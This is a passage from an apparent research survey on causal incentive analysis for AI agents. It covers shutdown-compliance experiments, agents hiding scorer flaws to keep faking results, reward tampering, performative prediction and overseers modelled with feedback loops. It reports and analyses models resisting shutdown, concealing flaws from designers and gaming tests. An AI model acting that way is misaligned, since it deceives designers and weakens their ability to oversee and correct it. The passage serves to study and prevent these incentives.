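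Thorstad objects that this is a single study of a harmless task, and that most of the stubborn resistance came from one model. The results also provide little evidence about which incentives training produced. Unlike the toy agents, GPT-5 had instructions to interpret, and adding one sentence to them took it from resisting in most runs to never resisting.

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested seven models by inserting shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work. They used 150 tasks or sessions from three collections, six kinds of request and ten positions in each recording, giving 63,000 tests in total. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request was genuine. They failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of tests, depending on the collection. The highest rate for a single model was 11.7 per cent, for Qwen 3.8 27B on command-line tasks.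 Some models confirmed the signature but carried on, saying they had work to finish.

Without the signature check, Qwen's rate on the same command-line tasks rose to 47.5 per cent and Fable 5's rose from 0 to 23 per cent. Biyani and colleagues also hid unauthorised shutdown requests in files and query results that the models read as they worked. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely ignored genuine requests, stopped for 26 of the 32 unauthorised ones, and Qwen stopped for none. To obey its overseer reliably, an agent needs a way to tell which requests come from her.

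The requests arrived at sampled positions, whatever the agent was doing, so the experimenters set H from outside. The test therefore measures obedience well, at least for the kinds of task and request it covers. But the model under test entered only when the request arrived, and the recorded work before that didn't have to be its own. This means the test can't detect a model that would have used the earlier part of the task to stop its overseer from wanting to shut it down.

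## Designers who respond to the agent they built

An overseer intervenes while an agent is working, whereas a designer usually studies what the agent did and then changes the objective or the training for the next round. The single-decision criteria assume a fixed objective, so they leave out the designer's response. An analyst can include it by adding one node for what the designer learns and another for the objective she sets next.

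### A flaw in the scoring

Suppose an automatic scorer grades a coding agent's work over two rounds. Honest work earns 0.4, but a flaw in the scorer lets the agent earn more by faking results. If the agent fakes openly in the first round, it earns 1 and reveals the flaw. The designer then fixes the scorer, so the agent can earn only 0.4 in the second round. If the agent fakes discreetly, it earns 0.8 and the designer notices nothing, so the agent can fake openly in the second round and earn 1.

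| First-round behaviour | First round | Second round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals the flaw | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Conceals the flaw | 0.8 | 1 | 1.8 |

An agent does better by revealing the flaw if its objective covers only the first round, but by concealing it if its objective covers both rounds.

The causal graph shows where the difference comes from. The agent's first-round behaviour affects its first-round score. It also affects what the designer learns, which affects the second-round scoring rule and so the second-round score. If the first-round score is the only utility node, no directed path leads to it through the designer's knowledge, so by the criterion of Everitt and colleagues the graph admits no instrumental control incentive on that knowledge. Once the second-round score is a utility node too, the graph admits an incentive on both the designer's knowledge and her scoring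 rule. (To keep a single decision in the graph, the analyst assumes that the agent does whatever scores best in the second round.)

The incentive exists in this example. The optimal two-round agent conceals the flaw and gets 1.8. If it behaved the same way but the designer knew what open faking would have taught her, it would get 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2. The agent therefore gains 0.6 from her ignorance, and gives up only 0.2 in the first round to maintain it.

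With other numbers, the agent might still reveal the flaw. If its objective gives the second round less than a third of the weight of the first, the 0.6 it gains later by concealing the flaw no longer makes up for the 0.2 it loses at first. The agent also does better by concealing the flaw only if the designer's chance of noticing open faking is more than 33 percentage points higher than her chance of noticing discreet faking. If she notices 90 per cent of open faking and 70 per cent of discreet faking, revealing yields 1.46 on average and concealing yields 1.38. Concealment would become more attractive if she got better at noticing only open faking.

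### Governments as designers

Economists have long debated a similar problem, in which a government sets the rules and the public adapts to them. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships in past data may no longer hold when the government changes its policy, because people's behaviour depended on the old policy.

Suppose unemployment is 5 per cent when inflation is what people expected, and falls by half a point for each point of unexpected inflation. People expect 2 per cent, so in years when inflation reaches 3 per cent, unemployment is 4.5 per cent. An economist who fits a line to data from these years will predict that permanent inflation of 6 per cent would bring unemployment down to 3 per cent. But people would come to expect 6 per cent, and unemployment would return to 5 per cent.

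Christopher Sims and others answered that policymakers' choices are part of the system. Governments react to events, and the public knows roughly how they react. Most policy decisions are familiar and barely change what people expect, so a model fitted to past data can still predict their effects. Truly new rules are rare, and people may anticipate them. If the public thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that inflation will switch from 2 to 6 per cent, it expects 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.4 per cent. Unemployment is then 5.2 per cent while inflation is still 2 per cent, before the government has changed anything.

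Both arguments apply to AI designers. If an agent has trained for many rounds under a designer who fixes every flaw she notices, its policy may already reflect her habit, and past records should predict fairly well how the agent will react to another fix. Those records would predict its behavior poorly if she started rewarding the agent for reporting flaws, because that changes the rule she follows when she responds.

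Pearl's tax example helps show which arrows an analyst should cut. Economists can treat taxation as exogenous when they compare policies, but Pearl complains that the analyses he could find also do so when fitting the model to past data. A designer who changed her scoring rule after bad months makes the same mistake if she assumes those changes were random.

When the designer compares two scoring rules for the next round, she can cut the arrow into the scoring rule, because she is asking what would happen under each. An analyst who asks what the agent gains from concealment has to keep that arrow, because the agent's behaviour helps determine which rule it will face. If the analyst cut it, the graph would omit an incentive that the agent still has.

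### Predictions that change what they predict

Designers also respond to a system when they retrain it on new data, which the previous version may have influenced. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when a designer repeatedly retrains a model on data that the previous model helped to produce.

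Suppose publishing a model's prediction, θ, makes the average outcome 2 + 0.5θ, and each retrained model predicts the average outcome under the previous one. If the first prediction is 0, the average outcome is 2, so the next model predicts 2. The average then rises to 3, and the following rounds give 3.5 and 3.75. The predictions converge to 4, where publishing the prediction produces an average outcome of 4. Perdomo and colleagues call a model that predicts 4 here performatively stable: it is the best model for the data it produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged.

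If the coefficient is 1.5 instead of 0.5, the predictions run 0, 2, 5, 9.5 and keep growing. A prediction of −4 would come true, but each retraining moves the model further away from it. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε limits how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the model, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss function, and β limits how quickly the loss function's slope changes. For squared error, γ equals β, so the threshold is 1, and the two coefficients fall on either side of it.

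The idea of a prediction that stays correct after people react to it is much older than machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an influential economic forecast necessarily invalidates itself. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that at least one forecast will come true if the outcome lies within fixed limits and varies continuously with the forecast.

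A stable model isn't necessarily the best one. In a banking version of one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, applicants belong to two groups of equal size. If the bank predicts that an applicant will repay with probability p, the actual probability is 0.6 + 0.2p in the stronger group and 0.2 + 0.2p in the weaker one. Retraining leads to predictions of 0.75 and 0.25, which match the actual repayment rates and have an average squared error of 0.1875. Predictions of 0.83 and 0.17 have a slightly lower error, 0.1833, even though the actual repayment rates are then about 0.77 and 0.23. By exaggerating the difference between the groups, the bank makes more of the stronger group repay and more of the weaker group default, so individual outcomes become easier to predict.

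Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate these two effects, which they call learning and steering. On data from the stable model, the exaggerated predictions would have an error of about 0.194. Fitting the existing data less well therefore raises the bank's error by about 0.007, while changing what its applicants do lowers it by about 0.011.

A designer who selects models by their error after deployment rewards them for steering the people they make predictions about, while one who trains each model only on existing data does not. *Performative Power* (2022) draws the same distinction for companies, and links a company's gains from steering to its power over the people it makes predictions about. As with the flawed scorer, the incentive depends on whether the objective includes what happens after other people respond.

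However, removing the incentive to steer doesn't guarantee a good result. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable model can be the worst possible one. For example, let the loss be θ²/2 − θz, and let the data z settle at 0.8θ once the designer deploys model θ. Each retraining multiplies θ by 0.8, so θ approaches 0. But the loss after deployment is −0.3θ², which is highest at 0, so each retraining increases the loss. The designer can't discover this by checking whether retraining still changes the model, because that check uses data collected under the current model, which don't show how a very different one would perform.

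These results also assume that people always respond to a given model in the same way. Perdomo and colleagues treat deployment as a do-intervention on the model's parameters, and require the same model to produce the same data whenever the designer deploys it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the environment reacting to each model as if it were the first. But people may remember earlier models and respond differently. If users trust forecasts less after seeing a few fail, the coefficient might drop from 0.5 to 0.3. The stable prediction would then move from 4 to about 2.9, and a designer who had stopped retraining at 4 would be wrong.

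The designer may also be learning from unrepresentative users. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) consider an app whose existing and potential users both react to its predictions. In the worst case, existing users act as predicted and the wider population does the opposite, so the model looks accurate on the available data but fails on everyone else. They find a fundamental trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it.

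### Tampering with the reward function

So far, the agent has influenced its next objective only through the designer. But a reward function is usually a computer program, and a capable agent might be able to change it directly. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) models both routes in a gridworld where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the reward function. The agent can also step on special squares that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and 1.

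They worked out what an optimal agent of each of five designs would do, without training any:

| Design | What the agent maximises | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Reward from whichever reward function is in force at each step | Makes rocks and diamonds both worth 1, then collects both |
| Current reward function, considering updates | Future results as scored by today's function, knowing that updates will change its later behaviour | Avoids the user and the special squares, and collects rocks |
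| Current reward function, ignoring updates | The same scores, but planning as if no update will change its behaviour | Neither avoids the user nor uses the special squares, and collects diamonds |
| Direct learning | The reward the user intends, which it infers from what the user tells it | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
| Counterfactual reward function | Reward from the function that would exist if it had followed a fixed, safe policy | Predicts that this function would reward diamonds, and collects them |

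The two designs that use the current reward function also behave differently with the flawed scorer. Both judge the second round by the unfixed scorer. The agent that considers updates foresees that a fix would make it do honest work, which the unfixed scorer also grades at 0.4. It expects 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 from revealing the flaw and 0.8 + 1 = 1.8 from concealing it, so it conceals the flaw. The agent that ignores updates plans as if it will fake openly in the second round whatever happens. It expects 1 + 1 = 2 from revealing the flaw and 0.8 + 1 = 1.8 from concealing it, so it reveals the flaw. This second agent has no incentive to influence the scoring rule, even though its objective covers both rounds.

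This protection lasts only if the designer's response is limited to the scoring rule. Suppose that after discovering the flaw she also gives the agent half as many tasks. The agent now expects 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 from revealing the flaw, so it conceals the flaw. Her response created a new causal path through the number of tasks, which the design did not cut when it cut the path through the scoring rule.

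Everitt and colleagues state assumptions that exclude some of these other paths. One is that the reward function is private, so it affects the environment only through the agent. This assumption fails if people inspect the function and treat the agent differently because of what they find. An agent might then change the function to convince them that it will cooperate. Another assumption, needed for the update-considering design, is that the reward function carries no information about how the environment will behave. If it does, an agent might tamper with the function to see how the user reacts.

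The counterfactual design works poorly when the designer learns from the agent. A safe policy would presumably never exploit the flaw, so under that policy the designer might never have found it. The agent can then ignore the fix, because she wouldn't have made it if the agent had behaved safely. Direct learning lets the agent treat the fix as evidence of what she wants, but the agent can misread it if its assumptions about her are wrong. The agent also has an incentive to get more information from her, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it might do so by forceful interrogation.

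### Ignoring one route to the reward

Rewarding a recommender for the clicks of users with their original opinions belongs to a broader family of designs. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, start by identifying a "delicate" part of the world, which is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. Political beliefs are one example. They then train the agent on

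U(a, Z_default)

This is the utility action a would have if the delicate part, Z, took the value it would have had under some default action. Effects of a that pass through Z no longer count.

In the first experiment, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1, and the short way earns 10 but is blocked by a person. A standard agent pushes the person into a river and earns 10. When the person's position is treated as the delicate part, the agent has no reason to change it, so it takes the long way and earns 1. If this agent makes random moves 10 per cent of the time, it sometimes pushes the person in by accident, and it responds to the person's new position by taking the short way.

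The second experiment simulated recommendations to ten types of user, whose interest in a topic grows whenever they see an article about it. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty to the service as something the recommender could legitimately influence. Over 100 runs, path-specific objectives slowed the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy. The drift continued because even random recommendations change users' preferences in this simulation, and accurate ones show users the same topics more often.

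The method therefore requires the delicate part to be stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues think stability is hard to prove. They also point out that experiments can't measure path-specific effects lasting more than one step, so a designer has to use a simulation or make further assumptions.

With the flawed scorer, the designer could treat her own knowledge as delicate. If the default is that she hasn't noticed the flaw, the agent's total is 1 + 1 = 2 for revealing it and 0.8 + 1 = 1.8 for concealing it. If the default is that she has noticed it, the totals are 1.4 for revealing and 1.2 for concealing. The agent reveals the flaw in both cases, because its choice no longer affects the second-round score.

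The default value must not depend on the agent's actions, even indirectly, and a designer can easily break this rule when she updates the system. Suppose she scores the recommender using opinions measured at the start of each month. Changes in opinion during the first month don't affect that month's score, but they do affect the second month's baseline. With the numbers from the earlier example, a recommender that showed polarising posts in the first month would average 0.58 predicted clicks per post in the second, compared with 0.46 after neutral posts. An objective that adds the two months' scores therefore restores the incentive to polarise users, although each month's score is safe on its own.

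### Selecting among trained systems

A designer can also extend an objective unintentionally. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study systems that could perform better by changing their own future data, for example by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. They call an incentive hidden if the learning algorithm doesn't respond to it.

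In one of their tests, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always adds half a point to the present reward, but cooperating adds a full point to the next one. The researchers trained the agent to maximize only the present reward, so it should defect. The ordinary learning algorithms they used as a baseline defected almost every time.

The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. Agents often learned to cooperate, especially in large populations, although each still trained only on its present reward. One explanation is that the selection process rewards results over a longer period. Another is that an agent that cooperates on one move probably also cooperated on the previous move, so its present reward tends to be higher. The second mechanism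 can work without selection. In three of five runs, a Q-learning agent cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time, even though it ignored future rewards.

In a simulated news recommender, population-based training improved accuracy but also made users' interests change faster and by more. The extra change appeared only in systems that were more than 60 per cent accurate, which suggests that less accurate systems couldn't exploit the incentive.

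A company that keeps its best-performing models and discards the rest runs a similar selection process. Suppose it trains ten coding agents on first-round scores alone, and one happens to conceal the flaw in its scorer. If each agent has its own scorer, the company sees nine totals of 1.4 and one of 1.8 after two rounds. It copies the agent that scored 1.8, and concealment spreads, although no agent's objective covered the second round.

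Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves agents between copies of the environment so that a different agent benefits from each one's earlier actions. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the baseline level in simple tests, with some exceptions in small populations. It didn't work well in the recommender. When Farquhar and colleagues repeated that experiment, context swapping initially slowed learning and so reduced the drift in preferences, but later it improved accuracy, and the drift became larger than it was without swapping.

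The designer of the coding agents could get a similar benefit by giving them all the same scorer. If any agent reveals the flaw, she fixes it for all of them, and each earns 0.4 in the second round. The agents that revealed the flaw then total 1.4 and the one that concealed it totals 1.2, so selection favours revealing. This works only while at least one agent reveals the flaw. If all ten concealed it, each would total 1.8, and she would have no better-performing alternative to copy.

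### Joining the designer's model to the agent's

As the designer's responses become more complicated, an analyst may want to model her and the agent separately and connect the two models. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* provides a way to do this. A model can have root variables, for which it specifies neither a rule nor a probability. Another model can supply their values, and the variables the two models share form a "bridge".

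In the flawed scorer example, the first model covers the agent's first-round behaviour and the designer's response, and the second covers the next round. The scoring rule connects the two models. The analyst solves the second model first and finds that the second round is worth 1 with the flawed scorer and 0.4 with the fixed one. She adds these values to the first-round scores and gets 1.8 for concealing and 1.4 for revealing. With ten possible policies in each round and two possible scorers, this method requires her to check about 30 cases instead of 100.

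Solving the models in this order is valid if the bridge is d-separated from the second model's utility, given the second model's decisions and what the agent observes before making them. The condition holds if the agent can see which scorer is in use. If it can't, its best second-round behaviour depends on how likely a fix is, and therefore on what it did in the first round.

The bridge also has to include everything from the first round that matters in the second. The paper illustrates this with a consumer who gets used to a high standard of living. Her later satisfaction depends on her past spending as well as her savings, so the bridge has to include both. Similarly, discreet faking might leave the designer suspicious even though she hasn't found the flaw. If her closer checks reduce the second-round score from 1 to 0.5, concealing the flaw yields 1.3, which is less than the 1.4 from revealing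 it. An analyst who used only the scoring rule as the bridge would wrongly predict concealment.

The framework so far covers only a single agent, and its developers leave models with several agents to future work. The analyst therefore has to model the designer as a fixed rule, such as "fix every flaw you notice". If the designer chooses her rule with the agent's reaction in mind, the analyst needs to model a game with two players. For example, she might offer the agent a bonus for revealing the flaw. Any bonus above 0.4 would make revealing the better choice, provided the agent can't plant flaws to collect it.

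The combined graph also can't contain loops, but the agent's behaviour affects the designer's choices, which affect the agent's later behaviour. The analyst therefore has to draw separate nodes for each round and decide how many rounds to include. If she stops after the first, she will miss the incentive to conceal the flaw.

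## Feedback loops and causal models with cycles

Drawing separate nodes for each round keeps the graph free of loops, as the incentive criteria require. In the models that Everitt and colleagues use, the analyst works out each variable's value from its causes, starting with the exogenous variables. If two variables cause each other, as risk and oversight often do, the analyst can't work out either value before the other.

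Suppose a coding agent attempts 10 unsafe shortcuts a day, and each hour of oversight, O, prevents two of them. Let R, for risk, be the average number that get through. The overseer spends half an hour on oversight for every shortcut that gets through:

R = 10 − 2O

O = 0.5R

Substituting the second equation into the first gives R = 10 − R, so R = 5 and O = 2.5.

### Setting the hours or changing the rule

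To reduce shortcuts, the company could order the overseer to work 4 hours a day, however many shortcuts get through. This hard intervention, do(O = 4), replaces the second equation and gives R = 2. The company could instead tell her to work 2 hours for every shortcut that gets through. This soft intervention changes the second equation to O = 2R, so R = 10 − 4R, which again gives R = 2 and O = 4. A manager who saw only the daily totals couldn't tell which intervention the company had used.

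The order and the responsive rule have different effects once something else changes. Suppose a new version of the agent attempts 14 shortcuts a day. If the overseer works a fixed 4 hours, R rises to 14 − 8 = 6. If she follows the responsive rule, R = 14 − 4R, so R rises only to 2.8 and her hours rise to 5.6. The order deletes the arrow from risk to oversight, while the responsive rule keeps and strengthens it. In general, if O = cR, each extra attempt adds 1/(1 + 2c) to the number that get through. That is half a shortcut under the original rule and a fifth under the responsive one, compared with a whole shortcut when the hours are fixed.

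### Unrolling the loop in time

One way to remove the loop is to give each variable a separate node for each day. If the overseer sets her hours each morning based on the previous day's count, today's oversight affects today's risk, which affects tomorrow's oversight. The arrows only run forwards in time, so the graph has no cycles.

To draw this graph, the analyst has to know how quickly the overseer reacts, which the two original equations don't specify. Suppose the overseer applies the original rule in full every morning. After a day with 6 shortcuts she works 3 hours and 4 get through, so the next day she works 2 hours and 6 get through, and the pattern repeats forever. Under the responsive rule the swings grow. A day with 2.1 shortcuts is followed by days with 1.6, 3.6 and then 0. The day after that she doesn't watch at all, and all 10 attempts get through.

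If each day she instead closes only a quarter of the gap between her current hours and the hours the rule calls for, her hours settle under both rules. When she switches to the responsive rule, they go from 2.5 to about 4.4, then 3.9, then 4.0. The equilibrium values are the same for the cautious overseer and the hasty one, but only the cautious one reaches them.

An intervention on an unrolled graph must also specify when it happens. Suppose the cautious overseer is following the original rule, and the company makes her work 4 hours for one day. Two shortcuts get through that day, 3.5 the next day and 4.25 the day after, as the count moves back toward 5. To hold it at 2, the company has to intervene every day. Similarly, in a graph of 30 days, a claim about the agent's incentive to influence "oversight" becomes 30 claims, one for each day.

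### Solving for the settled state

The alternative is to keep the loop and solve the equations simultaneously, as in the first calculation above. According to *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions* (2025), this is appropriate when the analyst cares about the settled state, or when measurements are less frequent than the fastest feedback. A company that keeps only monthly averages of a daily loop meets both conditions. However, the model no longer shows how long the system takes to settle, or whether it settles at all.

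Dadgostari and Nazemi (2026), in *Equilibrium Causal Games*, separate these questions for linear models. If the matrix B contains the direct effects of the variables on one another, and I is the identity matrix, the equations have exactly one solution when

det(I − B) ≠ 0

For the rule O = cR, this determinant is 1 + 2c. It equals 5 under the responsive rule, so there is one solution, but the hasty overseer reaches it only if she starts there.

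Other rules give no solution, or many. Suppose the overseer works 4 hours a day, spends half an hour cleaning up after each shortcut, and spends the rest of her time on oversight. Then O = 4 − 0.5R, and substituting gives R = R + 2, which no number satisfies. In practice the number of shortcuts would rise by 2 each day until cleaning up took all her time and every attempt got through. This outcome isn't a solution to the equations because they allow her oversight hours to be negative.

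If she works 5 hours instead, substituting gives R = R, so every count from 0 to 10 is a solution and the system stays wherever it starts. If she works 6 hours and each clean-up takes 45 minutes, there are three solutions once the analyst rules out negative values, with 0, 4 or all 10 shortcuts getting through. The solution at 4 is unstable, because a slightly higher count leaves her less time for oversight, which raises the count further.

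An intervention can also remove a model's only solution. Suppose the overseer with 4 hours and half-hour clean-ups also has an automatic filter that blocks half of the attempts she doesn't prevent. The filter blocks as many shortcuts as get through, so F = R, and R = 10 − 2O − F. Together with the equation for O, these have one solution, R = 2, F = 2 and O = 3. If an engineer then sets the filter to block exactly one shortcut a day, the equations reduce to R = R + 1, which has no solution.

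In *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables*, Bongers, Forré and colleagues (2021) identify a class of models in which this can't happen. They call a model simple if, for every subset of its variables, the equations for that subset have exactly one solution whatever values the other variables take. The original loop meets this condition, but the loop with the filter doesn't, because risk and oversight have no unique solution when the filter's value is held fixed.

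Simple models keep most of the convenient properties of models without cycles. Every question about observations, hard interventions and counterfactuals has a single answer in a simple model, and the model remains simple after any hard intervention. Setting one variable can change another only if a directed path in the graph leads from the first to the second, which is not guaranteed in other cyclic models.

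The test for independence does change. D-separation gives wrong answers in some cyclic models, so Bongers and colleagues use a stricter criterion called σ-separation. Under σ-separation, knowing a variable in the middle of a chain does not block the path if the next variable along the chain belongs to the same loop. D-separation still works for simple models whose variables are all discrete, and for linear ones under mild conditions.

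These guarantees cover only hard interventions. Changing a rule creates a new model, which the analyst has to check again. If a company replaced O = 0.5R with O = 4 − 0.5R, its model would go from being simple to having no solution.

### Intervening before or after the system settles

Intervening on a model of a system at equilibrium can give the wrong answer, even when the model has a unique solution. *Caveats for Causal Reasoning with Equilibrium Models* (Dash, 2003) compares two procedures. In the first, an analyst intervenes on a model of the changing system and then lets it settle. In the second, the analyst lets it settle first and then intervenes on the equations that describe the equilibrium. Researchers who build models from equilibrium data follow the second procedure, but real interventions follow the first, because they disturb the system and it then has to settle again.

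Dash's example is a gas in a cylinder, under a movable piston with a weight on top. Once the piston is at rest, the pressure balances the weight, and the pressure and temperature determine the piston's height. In convenient units, pressure equals weight, and height equals temperature divided by pressure. A weight of 10 and a temperature of 300 give a height of 30.

Now someone pins the piston at 30 and heats the gas to 360. In the settled model, setting the height removes only the equation for height, so the pressure still equals the weight and stays at 10. In reality the pins hold the piston in place, so the pressure no longer depends on the weight and rises to 360/30 = 12.

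The error is worse for the force that pushes the piston up from below. In the settled model, a larger force means a higher pressure and so a lower piston. But if someone applies a fixed force directly to the piston, it accelerates out of the cylinder and never reaches a new settled state, unless the force exactly matches the weight. Someone who increased the force to lower the piston would therefore raise it instead.

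An overseer with a target can produce both errors. Suppose she aims for 2 shortcuts a day, and each day adds a quarter of an hour of oversight for every shortcut above the target and removes the same amount for every shortcut below it. With 10 attempts a day, the system settles at R = 2 shortcuts and O = 4 hours, the same values that the fixed hours and the responsive rule produced. With 14 attempts a day, R settles at 2 again, but O rises to 6.

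Once her hours stop changing, her rule reduces to R = 2, and the hours follow from O = (10 − R)/2. If the company limits her to 3 hours, R rises to 10 − 6 = 4, but an analyst who removes the equation for O will predict that R stays at 2. If testers plant shortcuts so that she finds 5 every day whatever she does, she adds 45 minutes every day and never settles, but the settled model gives O = (10 − 5)/2 = 2.5.

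Dash offers a graphical warning for cases like the second one. A quantity can settle only if it affects its own rate of change. The overseer's hours normally do, because more oversight reduces the count and so slows the growth in her hours. Testers remove this feedback when they fix the count.

Collecting more data from the settled system doesn't solve the problem. Dash simulated the piston many times, recorded the variables at the start of each run and again after it settled, and gave each set of records to an algorithm that learns causal graphs. In a nearly linear version of the system, the algorithm found the graph of the changing system from the early records and the graph of the settled system from the late records, more reliably as the number of records grew. The graph learned from the late records correctly describes the settled data but wrongly predicts what happens when someone pins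 the piston.

In *Intervening and Letting Go*, Weinberger (2021) disputes the conclusion that such a graph is inadequate. He argues that some systems have two incompatible causal models, one for when an intervener fixes a certain variable and one for when she lets it vary, and that there is no basis for preferring either. On this view, R = 2 is the right model of the overseer who adjusts her hours freely, although it can't predict what happens when the company limits them. This seems right as long as the analyst keeps track of which model she is using. She should let the overseer's hours vary to find out what an agent gains from attempting more shortcuts, and fix them to find out what a limit on those hours would do.

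Causal constraints models, which Tineke Blom, Stephan Bongers and Joris Mooij introduced in 2019, can represent both cases together. As *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) explains, they were responding to the inflexibility of ordinary structural models in describing dynamical systems at equilibrium. Instead of assigning one equation to each variable, a causal constraints model lists constraints and specifies the interventions under which each one holds. The overseer with a target needs two:

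- R = 2, unless someone sets O.
- R = 10 − 2O, unless someone sets R.

If the company sets O to 3, only the second constraint applies, and it correctly gives R = 4. If testers set R to 5, the first constraint still applies and conflicts with that value, so the model correctly has no settled state. Constraints can also record where a system started, which matters for the overseer with a 5-hour day, whose equations allow any count from 0 to 10. But to decide when each constraint holds, the analyst still has to study how the system behaves away from equilibrium.

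### The thermostat problem

An overseer who always brings the count back to 2 also makes her effect hard to measure. A thermostat creates the same problem. On cold days the boiler burns more gas and the house stays at 20 degrees, so gas use and indoor temperature are uncorrelated in the household's records. Someone who didn't know about the thermostat might conclude that burning gas doesn't heat the house.

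Suppose the number of shortcuts the agent attempts each month varies around an average of 10, with a standard deviation of 2. Each month the overseer's daily hours settle at the number that lets 2 shortcuts through, apart from random errors with a standard deviation of six minutes. Over many months, the correlation between her hours and the number of shortcuts that get through is only about −0.1. Fitting a straight line to the data gives an estimate that an extra hour of oversight a day prevents 0.02 shortcuts a month, a hundredth of the true figure.

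The effect is hidden because two influences cancel. More attempts raise the count directly but also lead to more oversight, which lowers it. Algorithms that learn causal graphs usually assume faithfulness, meaning that variables are independent only when the structure of the graph makes them so. A good controller violates this assumption because it adjusts accurately enough to make the two influences cancel.

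Looser control can be even more misleading. Under the original rule, O = 0.5R, the company would record 2.5 hours and 5 shortcuts in a month with 10 attempts a day, and 3.5 hours and 7 shortcuts in a month with 14. Each extra hour appears to add two shortcuts, although it actually prevents two.

A record of the agent's attempts would help only if the overseer's hours differed between months with the same number of attempts. If her control were perfect, they never would. Her six-minute errors would in principle let the analyst recover the true effect, but only by detecting differences of about 0.2 shortcuts a day. A better method is to add or remove half an hour of oversight at random each day and tell the overseer not to compensate. With 10 attempts a day, 1 shortcut gets through on the longer days and 3 on the shorter ones, so an hour of oversight prevents 2.

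Without such an experiment, the mistake can carry over into an incentive analysis. A graph learned from the monthly records would probably have no arrow from oversight to risk, so an analyst would conclude that the agent has nothing to gain from weakening oversight. A manager might take the same records as proof that oversight wastes money and abolish it, which would raise the count from 2 to 10.

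### Incentive criteria for graphs with loops

All four single-decision criteria apply to an unrolled graph if the analyst considers one decision at a time and specifies a policy for each later decision. Unrolling also helps with value of information, whose definition excludes observations that the decision affects. In the looped graph, an overseer's hours affect the count she observes, but in the unrolled graph she observes yesterday's count, which today's decision can't change.

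In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) use an unrolled graph in this way to compare two training methods. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that come after it. Their method credits an action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's approval, which reflects how useful she expects the action to be later. They prove that ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent an instrumental control incentive on all later states and rewards, while their method gives it one only on the current state, the current reward and the approval.

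They tested the method on a language model that first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. With the new method, it earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on high-quality tests it hadn't seen.

This protection requires that no arrow run from later states to the overseer's approval. If she waits to see how an action turns out before approving it, that arrow exists, and the agent can again gain from influencing those states. The experiments confirmed that multi-step cheating can return in this case. Even without the arrow, the agent has an incentive to make the overseer think an action will turn out well.

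No published proof extends the four criteria to graphs that keep their loops. Each one runs into a different obstacle:

| Concept | Obstacle in a graph with a loop |
|---|---|
| Value of information | The definition excludes every variable that is in a loop with the decision |
| Response incentive | The criterion uses d-separation to discard useless observations, and d-separation can fail |
| Value of control | A new rule for a variable may leave the equations with no solution or with several |
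| Instrumental control incentive | The completeness proof copies the decision along a path, but a route through a loop may visit the same variable twice |

Simple models would remove some of these obstacles. Their counterfactuals have definite values, so the definitions of response and instrumental control incentives make sense for them. A decision also can't affect a variable that no directed path connects it to. This is the main step in proving that the criterion for instrumental control incentives is sound, so the soundness half of the result can probably be extended to simple models. But the model would have to stay simple under every policy the agent might choose, which is a demanding condition when the decision is part of the loop. An AI overseer that could choose any rule for its hours could choose O = 4 − 0.5R. The model would then have no solution, so that rule would have no expected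 utility to compare with those of other rules.

In the closest recent work, Dadgostari and Nazemi combine games with cyclic causal models. An analyst can change a variable, a player's payoffs or the set of players and solve for the new equilibrium. Their graphical test for independence is sound under certain solvability conditions, but it isn't complete, so it misses some independences. They don't define incentives or give criteria for them.

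The shortcut example is a case such criteria would need to cover. Suppose the agent earns a point for every shortcut that gets through, and chooses between attempting 10 and 14 a day while the overseer follows the responsive rule. Attempting 10 yields 2 points and attempting 14 yields 2.8, so it attempts 14. If it attempted 14 while oversight stayed at 4 hours, the level that 10 attempts would lead to, it would get 6 points. The difference between 6 and 2.8 means the agent has an instrumental control incentive on oversight. In the looped graph, the path from the decision to the points passes through risk twice, before and after oversight, so the existing completeness proof doesn't apply. In the unrolled graph, the path passes through today's risk, tomorrow's oversight and tomorrow's risk, which are separate nodes, so the ordinary criterion detects the incentive.

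The company could remove this incentive by fixing the overseer's hours at 4, because the agent's choice would then not affect them. But the agent would still attempt 14 shortcuts, and 6 would get through every day instead of 2.8.

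## Whether an agent can treat its own choice as an intervention

In the shortcut example, the analyst set the agent's choice to 10 or 14 attempts a day and compared what followed from each. But the causes of a real agent's choice, such as its training and instructions, may also affect the outcome without going through the choice. The choice then fails Woodward's condition M3, and different conclusions follow from observing it than from setting it.

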